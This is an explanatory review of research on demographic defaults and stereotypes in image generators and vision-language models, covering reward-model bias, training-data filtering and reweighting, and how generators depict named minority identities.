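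In one experiment, CLIP's associations visibly changed a picture. Wolfe and Caliskan started an early generator from a portrait and used CLIP to steer it towards "an American person". The skin became lighter whatever the person's race, and for Black people a patch of the forehead became 35% brighter. But the prompt named a nationality, so we can't infer from this what CLIP would do with "a person".

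### Male defaults in models that read images

The CLIP studies explain the racial default better than the male one. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) look for a male default inside vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They made pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, 60 per occupation, discarded any with visible signs of gender, and showed the rest to four open models.

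When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always gave gender-neutral answers. But when asked to guess the person's gender in one word, the models mostly answered "male", even for occupations where nearly all American workers are women.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Female" guesses, lowest and highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 0% |
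| Pilot | 7.0% | 12–42% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 12–18% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 42–67% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 3–12% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 3–28% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 27–60% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 60–88% |

Marin-Llobet and colleagues converted the models' internal representation of each image patch into the form the models use for text, then checked whether the nearest gendered words were male or female. For construction workers and firefighters, the representation leaned male from the first layers to the last. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers, but that lean collapsed before the model answered, and no occupation showed the reverse pattern.

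Interventions on two of the models show that the female lean in the middle layers influences the answer. In Qwen2-VL, removing a single "gender direction" from a middle layer cut "female" guesses for nurses from 65% to 30%. Adding a female direction at the middle layers raised "female" guesses from about 22% to 100%, averaged over three occupations that had mostly received male guesses. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. The experiments do not locate the part of the network that later suppresses the female lean.

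The study also provides evidence on whether safety training creates the default. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL with its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The base version showed a milder form of the same collapse, so at least in this model, the later training strengthened an asymmetry that was already there.

It is still unclear why the default is male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that a surplus of men in the data can explain it, because the pattern also appears in occupations whose data are unlikely to be mostly male. They suggest that the models, like many people, generally expect a worker to be a man. That idea doesn't fit the results for pilots very well, since two of the models guessed "female" for about 40% of pilots but only 12% of hairdressers. Details of the particular pictures probably matter too. A faceless figure can still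 have a build that looks male, and the researchers repeated the test with real photographs for only two kinds of scene.

Models that interpret images also perform a different task from models that generate them, so a male default in one kind does not guarantee one in the other. In Balestri's audit, Gemini generated mostly women.

### Training on human preferences

After the initial training, developers often adjust a generator towards pictures that people like. They collect human choices between pictures, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use its scores to fine-tune the generator or to pick the best of several pictures. If a reward model gives higher scores to white faces, it can strengthen the default without any change in the captions. (Filtering the training data for safety can also shift it.)

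In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on three fast generators. They used neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", but searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman. Then they adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward model's score, leaving the prompt and the generator unchanged. With the reward model HPS, 89.2% of the people who had not looked white at the start looked white at the end. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences. People who had looked white at the start nearly always stayed that way. Raising the ImageReward score also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

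CLIP can also serve as a reward model by scoring how well a picture matches its prompt. Used this way, it turned 36.2% of the non-white people white. CLIP wasn't trained on preferences between pictures, so such preferences cannot fully explain the shift. We would expect this result if CLIP scored white faces as a better match for captions that don't mention race.

The unusual starting noise makes this result harder to interpret, since almost any adjustment might have returned the picture to the generator's own default. Abdel Magid and colleagues partly addressed this by lowering the scores instead of raising them. Non-white people then mostly kept their apparent race, so the direction of the adjustment mattered. They also had the reward models score sets of existing pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest on average, even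 for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". In many occupations where most workers are women, the reward models still scored male faces higher, but they showed no matching tendency to score women higher in mostly male occupations.

This probably comes partly from the people whose choices trained the reward models. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, *From Preferences to Prejudice*, a 2025 study of video generators, found gender and racial preferences in the human choices used to train HPS and PickScore. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) suggests that reward models also inherit a bias toward attractive faces, although its edited test images may have differed in quality as well as attractiveness. Such a bias would help explain why people in Alvero and colleagues' study rated generated faces as more attractive than real ones.

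These experiments show what reward models favour, and that optimising for higher scores can change a person's apparent race. They do not show that preference tuning made any released generator's default whiter or more male, because Abdel Magid and colleagues changed only the starting noise, not the generator. To test that, a developer would have to compare a generator's outputs for the same neutral prompts before and after tuning.

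## How does filtering the training data change the default?

Removing sexual images from the training data can make a generator's default more male, probably because the filter removes more pictures of women than of men. The best-documented case is an experiment OpenAI described in 2022, while preparing DALL-E 2 for release. OpenAI also found that giving extra weight to the kinds of picture the filter made scarcer partly corrects the shift.

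### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI did not want DALL-E 2 to learn to draw graphic violence or sexual content, so it trained classifiers to find such images among hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It began with a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each category. People then labelled more pictures, some that the classifiers had flagged and some that resembled violations they had missed. The filters removed doubtful pictures too, because OpenAI could train a model on more data later much more easily than it could make the model unlearn something. They removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures did not violate the company's content policy.

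To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it. But for the prompt "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered version drew more men than women.

OpenAI suspected two causes. The data may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more women. The classifiers may also have wrongly flagged harmless pictures of women more often than those of men. Separating the two causes would require a count of the wrongly removed pictures by gender, which OpenAI did not publish. Since most of the removed pictures were harmless, wrong flags could account for much of the gap.

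The classifiers used only the pictures, but each picture had a caption, so OpenAI could measure the filters' effect by counting words in the captions. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. This confirms that the filters affected women more, but the difference looks too small to explain the pictures of CEOs. If bare captions lost men and women at these rates, the men's share in the earlier doctor example would rise only from 74.1% to 75.8%. Or suppose the share of men among the CEOs rose from 80% to 95%. To cause that rise only by changing the proportions of men and women in the data, a filter that kept 94% of the men would have had to remove about 80% of the women.

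Guidance could explain some of the rest, but only if the filter removed relatively more women from pictures of CEOs than from pictures in general. In the idealised formula, the exponents of the odds with and without the prompt add up to 1, so guidance doesn't enlarge a change that multiplies both odds by the same factor. Chance may also have contributed, since OpenAI trained only one model of each kind and did not report how many pictures it compared.

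The word count also misses captions that don't mention gender, and the default for "a ceo" depends mainly on those captions. For example, the count would not include a woman in a photograph captioned "our new CEO".

### Repairing the balance with weights

The doctor example had 686 men and 240 women under bare captions. Suppose a sexual-content filter removes 2% of these men and 8% of these women. About 672 men and 221 women remain, and the men's share rises from 74.1% to 75.3%. A developer can undo this shift by counting each remaining man 1/0.98 = 1.02 times during training and each remaining woman 1/0.92 = 1.09 times, which returns the weighted totals to 686 and 240.

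With real data, nobody knows the removal rate for every kind of picture. OpenAI estimated the weights as follows:

1. Draw equal numbers of random images from the unfiltered and the filtered data.
2. Train a classifier to guess which of the two each image came from.
3. For each remaining image, divide the estimated probability of "unfiltered" by that of "filtered". If the classifier gives "unfiltered" a probability of 80%, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.
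4. Multiply the image's training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by this weight. A weight of 2 works like including the image twice.

In the doctor example, filtering reduces the share of photographs showing women from 25.9% to 24.7%. An ideal classifier that could distinguish only men from women would give a woman's photograph a 51.2% chance of coming from the unfiltered data. A woman's photograph would therefore get a weight of 1.05 and a man's 0.98. These weights have the same ratio as 1.09 and 1.02, so they restore the same balance.

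The classifier has to be fairly weak for the reweighting to work. Every remaining image has passed the filter, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give them all equal weights. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories without reproducing the filter.

OpenAI then trained the filtered model further with these weights. On the prompts where filtering had made the model more biased, its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" each differed by only 1% from those in the unfiltered data. Weighting also reduced the change in frequency that filtering had caused for most of the other words OpenAI checked.

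Reweighting the filtered data aims only to restore the balance of the unfiltered data, in which CEOs were already mostly men. It also cannot replace what the filter removed. If the filter removes every photograph of a doctor teaching breast examination, no such photographs remain to be given more weight.

### Why small marked groups are the most exposed

In the doctor example, the model learns what "female doctor" looks like mainly from 60 photographs. If a filter removes half of them, giving each remaining photograph a weight of 2 restores their total weight, but the model still has only 30 photographs, which show fewer faces, ages and rooms. Removing half of the 686 photographs of men with bare captions would still leave 343.

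Image-based weights can also fail to restore the group that the filter reduced most. Suppose the filter removes half of the 60 women whose captions state their gender, perhaps because such captions often accompany pictures that focus on a woman's body, and 8% of the other 240. That is 16.4% of all the women. If the classifier can tell only that they are women, it gives those who remain the same weight, about 1.2 relative to the original totals. The women with gendered captions then count as 36 instead of 60, and those with bare captions count as 264 instead of 240. With the men's total restored to 686, the default becomes slightly less male than it was before filtering, but "female doctor" remains poorly represented.

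### Word lists and quality filters

A text filter removes a group most easily when people name it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a collection of English web pages from 2019 used to train language models. Its developers discarded every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. This removed 8% of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the text, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. When the researchers sorted a sample of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual categories. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

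The word list removed 42% of the pages whose language most resembled African American English and 32% of those closest to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those closest to white-aligned English. A model trained on tweets assigned these dialect labels, so they are rough for web pages. These rates imply that pages in African American English made up only about 0.11% of the collection before the list was applied, and 0.07% afterwards. Most of the scarcity therefore came from the web pages themselves or from earlier filters, and the word list made it worse.

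Words for sexual orientations, including "heterosexual", were the most likely of all the identity words to be filtered out. The removal of "heterosexual" fits the distinction between marked and unmarked identities, because a page about a husband and wife seldom uses the word. Some of the removals did serve the filter's purpose, however. In samples of 50 removed pages, most of those with "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, but 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither.

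In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied the same word list to newer web text, this time removing single sentences. This removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions their safety filters removed. But filters that kept text resembling Wikipedia, or pages popular on Reddit, removed more mentions of men than of women, so filtering does not always reduce women's share.

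For images, a quality filter can have the opposite effect. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined DataComp, a public collection of web images and captions. Its standard filter keeps the 30% of pairs in which the image and caption are most similar according to CLIP. In a sample of about 11,000 images with one face, Amazon's face-recognition software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the share of men rose from 58.7% to 62.1%. The ratio of men to women rose by 15%, compared with 9% in OpenAI's captions, though counts of faces and words are not strictly comparable.

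Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed more of a group that was already scarcer. Pairs with LGBTQ+ words in the caption also passed less often than those with other identity words. Captions containing "person" passed more often when they also contained words for men than when they contained words for women, as we would expect from a model that more readily labels men as just "a person". The pattern did not hold for race, where the filter most often removed faces that CLIP associated with Asian people, followed by white, Latino and Black people. White faces made up 66.8% of the sample before filtering, so the filter did not create the white majority.

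Reward models may have similar effects today, since developers also use them to filter generated images. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising images for reward model scores makes the people in them more sexualised. A developer who uses these scores to select training images could bring back some of what a safety filter removes.

### The case for filtering

OpenAI published no figure for how much explicit or violent output its filter prevented. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a different generator. The researchers trained it several times, varying the share of unsafe pictures in the data, and tested each version with 9,000 prompts designed to produce unsafe content and 1,000 harmless ones. They used automated classifiers to judge the results in nine categories, including violence, nudity and hate.

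| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe results, adversarial prompts | Unsafe results, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% (the collection as found) | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Filtering the collection as Friedrich and colleagues found it prevented about a fifth of the unsafe results from adversarial prompts. Compared with data that was 5% unsafe, it prevented about a third. It made no difference for harmless prompts. A model can apparently combine safe material into unsafe pictures, so filtering leaves a good deal of risk. Most of the training pictures were AI-generated. When the researchers used filtered real photographs instead, 23.1% of results across all prompts were unsafe, compared with 16.6%.

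The benefit was clearest for nudity and sexual content, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to the amount of unsafe training data. Filtering therefore works best in the category where it is most likely to remove pictures of women. A stricter filter also has less benefit per picture removed. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only pictures that all four of their classifiers labeled safe, they lost another 14.7% of the data, and the unsafe share fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Most of the lost pictures had been flagged by only one classifier.

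They found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but they did not measure the demographics of the people the models drew. They measured realism, agreement with the prompt and predicted human preference. The preference scores came from ImageReward, one of the reward models that ranked white people highest in Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests, so a model that drew white people more often by default could still score well.

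Filtering the training data has one clear advantage for models that anyone can download: users can switch off a prompt or output filter on their own copy, but they cannot easily teach the model what it never learned. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) contrast DALL-E 2 with the first versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on weakly filtered web data. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent, while Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 for this purpose. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter, because OpenAI also kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and checked prompts and images. Still, the great majority of such images show women and girls, so a filter that reduces women's share of the training data may also protect women in particular.

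### What developers disclose

A developer can also make the filter more precise. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones, for example for graphic sexualisation. This gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against drawing women. The people in early testers' pictures were mostly white, young and female. The new filters could have caused this, but the testers may just have asked for women more often. In OpenAI's later tests with neutral prompts, DALL·E 3 drew mostly men.

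Later documents give less detail. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes checks on prompts, uploaded images and finished pictures, but doesn't mention filtering the training data, though OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, for a video generator, has a section on it. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that developers of image models usually don't disclose details of their training data. For text models, Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent developers tend not to release their filtering code or results. Google's report on its Gemma models, for instance, mentions only that rules and classifiers removed harmful or low-quality content.

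Some indirect evidence suggests that developers still filter for nudity. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 downloadable generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year, with hate and self-harm rising steeply, but the share with nudity stayed flat. That would make sense if developers kept removing sexual images from the training data and paid less attention to the rest, though they could also have suppressed nudity after the initial training.

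None of this is enough to tell whether filtering contributed to the defaults in Balestri's audit. Outsiders would need at least the frequencies of identity words before and after filtering. In 2022, OpenAI took a few minutes to count a handful of such words in hundreds of millions of captions.

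## What changes in the picture when a minority identity is named?

Naming a minority identity in a prompt usually changes more than the identity of the people shown. They are also more likely to carry a flag or use a wheelchair, to be partly undressed, to look like cartoons, or to resemble one another than the people a generator draws by default. We would expect this if the generator learned the identity words from captions whose writers thought the identity worth mentioning. But naming a majority group can have some of the same effects, so these effects don't all come from the way people depict minorities.

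### Gender identities in early generators

*Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023) compared how image generators depict cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth, and non-cisgender people. It combined ten words, including "cisgender", "transgender", "nonbinary", "queer" and "two-spirit" (an Indigenous North American term), with words such as "woman" and "person", then put the resulting phrases into ten templates to make 231 prompts. Half of the templates were bare phrases, and the rest came from real captions, such as one about a person "at a corporate event". The researchers used prompts like "a woman" as the unmarked comparison because pictures with such captions nearly always show cisgender people.

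DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 each made four pictures per prompt, and six annotators labelled 984 of them. On a four-point scale of photorealism, pictures averaged 2.7 for unmarked terms and 2.2 for two-spirit terms. Pictures for "Latinx", a gender-neutral word for people of Latin American descent, averaged 2.8, so a marked word doesn't always make the picture less realistic.

The annotators saw actual or implied nudity in 14% of the two-spirit pictures and 12% of the trans ones, significantly more than for unmarked terms. They saw flags in 18% of the pictures for "queer", and text or symbols in 28% of those for nonbinary terms. The result for text and symbols is weak, because a study with this many comparisons can easily produce a p-value of 0.038 by chance. The true nudity rates may have been higher, since safety measures blocked some prompts and blacked out some pictures.

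Most people are cisgender, but captions rarely say so. Ungless and colleagues found nudity in 8% of the pictures for explicitly cisgender terms, which they consider high. If the nudity came only from the way people depict trans women and men, the word "cisgender" should not produce it, so part of it may come from naming a gender identity at all.

Ungless and colleagues suggest a narrower cause, that the models react to the fragment "gender" inside the word. *Exclusive Flux* (Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with "same-sex". Prompts for a romantic same-sex couple produced mostly pornographic pictures of a man and a woman, and "same-gender" produced fewer. Comparing "cis woman" with "cisgender woman" would test whether the fragment "gender" is the cause, since the phrases mean the same thing but only the second contains it. The 8% could also be due to chance,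 because Ungless and colleagues don't report whether it differs significantly from the unmarked rate.

*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a later, larger study that compares named majorities with named minorities, using pictures of objects. The researchers had five generators, including GPT Image-1 and Flux 2 Pro, draw cars, laptops and six other products. Some prompts named only the object, and others also said whom it was for, as in "car for women". They measured how much naming each group changed the colours, shapes and styles, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap with the pictures from object-only prompts).

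| Group named in the prompt | Average shift |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.234 |
| Asian people | 0.269 |
| Black people | 0.284 |
| Latinx people | 0.291 |
| Men | 0.266 |
| Women | 0.295 |

Naming white people or men changed the pictures almost as much as naming the other groups. However, each prompt had only 20 pictures, so chance alone would produce some shift. Removing that shift would lower all the figures and widen the relative gap between majorities and minorities.

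### Marked groups in AI-written descriptions

Language models also treat marked groups differently, and text makes it easier to see how. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with instructions such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 90 descriptions from each model for every combination of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders, 2,700 in all.

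To find the words that set a marked group apart, they compared each word's odds in two sets of descriptions:

z = (log odds in the marked set − log odds in the unmarked set) / standard error

Suppose "petite" makes up 30 of 10,000 words about Asian women and 2 of 10,000 words about white people. The difference in log odds is 2.71 and its standard error is 0.73, so z is 3.7. The actual method also adds counts from the rest of the descriptions, so that rare words don't produce extreme values. A word needed a z above 1.96 against every relevant unmarked group, which for Asian women were white people and men.

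The words for white people were mostly plain descriptions of appearance, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". Asian women were described as "petite" and "delicate", Latina women were described as "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and Black women were associated with "strength" and "resilience". The words for nonbinary people included "gender", "identity" and "norms", as if their gender were the main thing about them. The words "culture" and "heritage" set several non-white groups apart from white people.

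None of the top words was negative, so a filter for insults would miss the pattern. A list of known stereotypes can also mislead. By one such list, GPT-3.5's descriptions of white people were more stereotypically Black than its descriptions of Black people, because it often called white people "tall" and "athletic". Cheng and colleagues compared the models' descriptions with those people wrote for the same prompts. The models used more stereotypical words, but from a narrower range of words that sound like compliments.

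Cheng and colleagues decided in advance which groups were unmarked, and every prompt named a group, including "white man". The descriptions of white people therefore also show some effects of naming, such as one in which a white man worries about forgetting his sunscreen.

More recent research confirms that the differences persist but doesn't measure whether they have shrunk. *Marked Personas* inspired several follow-ups, and *Unequal Voices* (2025) reports identifiable differences, on three separate measures, between what language models write in queer and non-queer contexts.

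### Stereotyped symbols

The stock symbol for disability is a wheelchair. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, made about 120,000 pictures with 17 generators, including Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini, to compare neutral prompts with versions that named a disability. When the prompt said "disabled" or "mobility impaired", all the generators drew mostly wheelchairs. Pictures of blind people often showed blindfolds, and pictures of deaf people tended to emphasise hands. In the United States, 28.7% of adults have a disability but only 12.2% have a mobility impairment, and many of the people with a mobility impairment don't use a wheelchair.

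The people also became older. When the prompt included "disabled", old white women appeared about 11 times as often as when it mentioned no disability, and young white women appeared about a third as often. Disability becomes more common with age, so some of this shift is accurate.

Caption writers probably mention a disability mainly when it is visible or is the subject of the picture. A photograph of a deaf accountant at work may be captioned just "accountant". Guidance can then exaggerate whatever distinguishes the pictures that do mention disability. Suppose a wheelchair appears in 20% of the pictures captioned "disabled person" and in 1% of pictures of people generally. By the idealised guidance formula, at a scale of 3, the odds of a wheelchair become 0.25³ × 99², or about 153 to 1, so wheelchairs would appear in about 99% of the generated pictures. Real samplers exaggerate less, but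 the example shows how a symbol can dominate generated pictures without being typical of the group, or even of the pictures captioned with its name.

For nationality, the symbol is often clothing. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (*Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, 2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of people from 16 countries doing everyday activities such as cooking, hiking and working. They used CLIP to compare these pictures with pictures of "a person" from the same country with no activity specified. The average similarity was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Americans' clothes changed to suit the activity, while Mexicans still wore sombreros and Egyptians wore pharaohs' headcloths to cook. CLIP compares whole pictures, so backgrounds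 also affect the scores, but the researchers saw the same pattern in the clothing when they looked at the pictures.

In *Back to the Communities* (2025), evaluators from Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Uganda recognised the clothes in generated images as belonging to their cultures, but found them too heavily patterned and unlike what people wear now.

Someone in Cairo has little reason to write "Egyptian" under a photograph of a friend, but a visitor has more reason to, and may choose to photograph whatever looks most Egyptian. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that tourists took about 47% of the pictures from underrepresented countries in one large photo collection. This supports the caption explanation, although it doesn't show what the tourists wrote.

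Image models also use symbols to depict identities that have no fixed appearance. The magazine Xtra criticised AI-generated pictures in the Cass Review, a British report on gender care for young people, for showing nonbinary youth with short pink hair.

### Sexualisation

In the pictures of couples that Vonderhaar and colleagues generated with Fluxmania V, a version of the image generator Flux, 54.4% of the gay men were partly or fully nude, compared with 14.7% of the heterosexual men. These rates may not apply to other versions of Flux.

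Captions could produce such a gap even if most photographs of a group are innocuous. Suppose 5% of online pictures of trans women are pornographic. If all of those have "transgender" in the caption, but only a tenth of the others do, then 34% of the pictures with the word are pornographic. Pornographic sites do use identity words as labels. *AI porn isn't regulated* (Uncloseted Media and GAY TIMES, 2026) reports that "Lesbian" and "Transgender" were Pornhub's two most viewed categories of 2025. That ranking is based on views, not captions, so the real proportions remain unknown.

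Reward models may be another cause, besides captions. Abdel Magid and colleagues also adjusted pictures to raise their scores from the reward model PickScore, using prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". The share of pictures that a classifier rated as at least mildly sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The prompts named gender for both women and men, so naming it alone cannot explain the difference.

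The effect also depends on the generator. In *Imagining the Far East* (2025), East Asian users judged pictures of East Asian women and found racial stereotypes fairly rare. Stable Diffusion sexualised the women most, while DALL-E made them look the most Western. Stable Diffusion's early training data was weakly filtered, which may explain part of the difference, but the study did not test this.

Generators can also present women as something to look at without undressing them. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of pictures, made by several generators, that differ in the requested gender. In these pairs, the man does the job while the woman poses for the camera. This would make sense if captions that specify a woman's gender often belong to portraits of her rather than pictures of the work.

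### Loss of realism

All three generators that Ungless and colleagues tested struggled with "two-spirit". They often drew two people, apparently from a literal reading of the word, and many of the pictures were abstract or cartoonish. A model trained on few photographs captioned with a word has to rely on the word's parts and on other kinds of pictures captioned with it. For gender identities, these may include flags, posters and diagrams, which would also explain the text and symbols in the pictures of nonbinary people.

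Scarce training data can cause similar failures for objects. Rege and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 drew poor pictures of a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, and that a more detailed prompt did not fix them.

Image generators can now draw convincing people, so the remaining problem is often accuracy. The evaluators in *Back to the Communities* found nothing obviously wrong with most pictures, but rated them only somewhat true to life. People outside the culture may not notice such inaccuracies, which are subtler than caricature.

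### Sameness within the group

When a generator draws a marked group, its pictures often look alike. In Vonderhaar and colleagues' pictures, 97.7% of the nonbinary people were masculine-looking and wore feminine clothes. Choi and colleagues found that in 26.6% of their combinations of model, object and group, all 20 pictures matched on at least one attribute. For example, every laptop for women might be rose gold.

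Lichtenberg and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. The score is 1 if all the pictures are identical and equals the number of pictures if they have nothing in common. The two groups of pictures dominated by wheelchairs scored 1.96, while the most varied group scored 2.86.

Marked captions could cause this because, as in the earlier doctor example, they are scarce and cover an unusual sample of the group. Collecting many more captions of the same kind would fix only the scarcity.

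*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that ethnic terms produced the least varied skin tones of all the stigmatised identities in an earlier study. A user who names an ethnicity is asking for a somewhat narrower range of skin tones, so that finding alone doesn't show that the range was too narrow.

Faces are a better test, because people of the same ethnicity still have different faces. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) generated faces and discarded near-duplicates. With the generator Z-Image-Turbo, it discarded 70% of the West African faces but only 26% of the Northern European ones. Face-recognition software may exaggerate this gap, since it ranked the groups in a similar order when comparing real faces.

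The researchers therefore also measured how much more alike the generated faces were than real ones. With the generator Qwen, this excess similarity was 2.2 times as large for non-white groups as for white groups. FLUX.2 [klein] came closer to treating the groups equally, with a ratio of 1.1, but it made faces in all groups much more alike than Qwen did, and 40% of its faces were near-duplicates.

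Text models have a similar problem. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in AI output, cites evidence that text about minority identities is more predictable than other text.

### What has improved

The clearest improvement is in picture quality, but the evidence on stereotypes is mixed. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion XL with DALL·E 3, whose developer had taken more steps to diversify its pictures. Both models' pictures of "a person with a disability" most resembled their pictures of people with mobility impairments, but the skew was weaker in DALL·E 3. For mental disorders, human raters found DALL·E 3's pictures more negative than Stable Diffusion XL's, although an automatic measure rated them less negative. DALL·E 3 drew more detailed scenes, and the details can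 add stereotypes.

Newer generators aren't consistently more varied either. Choi and colleagues measured how strongly a few attribute values dominate, with lower scores meaning more variety. The older Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.40, compared with 0.34 for Imagen 4, 0.55 for GPT Image-1 and 0.63 for Qwen-Image. None of these studies repeats Ungless and colleagues' prompts on current models, so we can't say how much the nudity or flags have declined.

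### How people want to be shown

Naming a minority identity is often the only way to get a picture of it. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), a vision-language model labelled only 332 of about 5.7 million generated people nonbinary. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found no androgynous people in 15,000 pictures of hospital staff from six generators. Appearance doesn't determine anyone's gender, but a user who wants a visibly androgynous doctor will probably have to ask for one.

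Visible signs of an identity can also be welcome. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite research in which disabled people preferred avatars that reflected their own experience, which for some will include a wheelchair. The problem arises when a generator shows disabled people only in wheelchairs.

Ungless and colleagues surveyed 35 non-cisgender people who had some familiarity with AI. All but two could imagine the technology harming people like them, and on average they rated the likely harm as moderate. They also rated seven ways of handling identity words, from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 7 (extremely satisfied).

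| Proposal | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Train on more pictures of people who are not cisgender | 5.3 |
| Change nothing | 3.5 |
| Add a warning that the picture might be offensive | 3.0 |
| Ignore the identity word, but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 |
| Ignore the identity word and explain why | 2.7 |
| Ignore all gender identity words | 2.5 |
| Ignore only words for people who are not cisgender | 2.0 |

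Respondents preferred leaving the stereotypes in place to every proposal that ignored their identity. Some saw promise in a symbol such as a pin or flag because it doesn't require a person to look a certain way, while others thought it would single people out. Several wanted to adjust the picture afterwards, which would let each user decide.

In interviews, four of the respondents asked for authentic pictures that reflect the variety of gender expression around the world. They worried about pictures that mix masculine and feminine features inappropriately, and about warnings that would associate their community with offensiveness. They also saw possibilities, such as pictures that match a person's own sense of self.

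The survey and interviews don't represent everyone concerned. Thirty of the 35 respondents were white, nearly all lived in Western countries, and none of the four interviewees was a trans woman, although pictures of trans women were among those that most worried the researchers. Respondents also saw a risk in the most popular proposal, because a labelled collection of pictures of trans people could help someone build a system to identify them.

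## Does naming an identity override the default?

Naming an identity often overrides the default, but generators follow a request that fits the stereotype much more reliably than one that contradicts it. Qwen-Image, an open generator from Alibaba, draws a man for "a mover helping with relocation". *IMPLICIT-Bench* found that it still drew a man in every sampled picture when the prompt was "a woman mover helping with relocation". In the scenes where Qwen-Image's default is strongest, requests that contradict the stereotype succeed only about half the time, and nearly a third of the pictures show the stereotype anyway.

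### Early examples

Soon after Stable Diffusion came out, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) reported in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* that the prompt "a poor person" produced faces with dark skin. When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, along with features such as blue eyes. For an African man and his "fancy house", the model drew a simple hut or a broken building. For "a wealthy African man and his house", the man wore a suit, but the house looked the same.

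OpenAI's DALL·E had measures against stereotyping, and its pictures of people at work varied in skin tone and apparent gender. But when Bianchi and colleagues gave it the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled people in the pictures seemed to be listening to someone else. The problem disappeared when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde". They chose striking examples and didn't report success rates, so the examples show that the failure happens but not how often.

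In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) measured "stereotypical pull". They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate pictures of people of 135 nationalities from three kinds of prompt: the nationality alone, the nationality with a known stereotype of it, and the nationality with an attribute that wasn't a stereotype of it. For 121 nationalities, the pictures generated from the nationality alone were closer to the stereotyped pictures than to the non-stereotyped ones, as measured by CLIP. Pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like those of a poor one, while pictures of rich and poor Swiss people looked clearly different.

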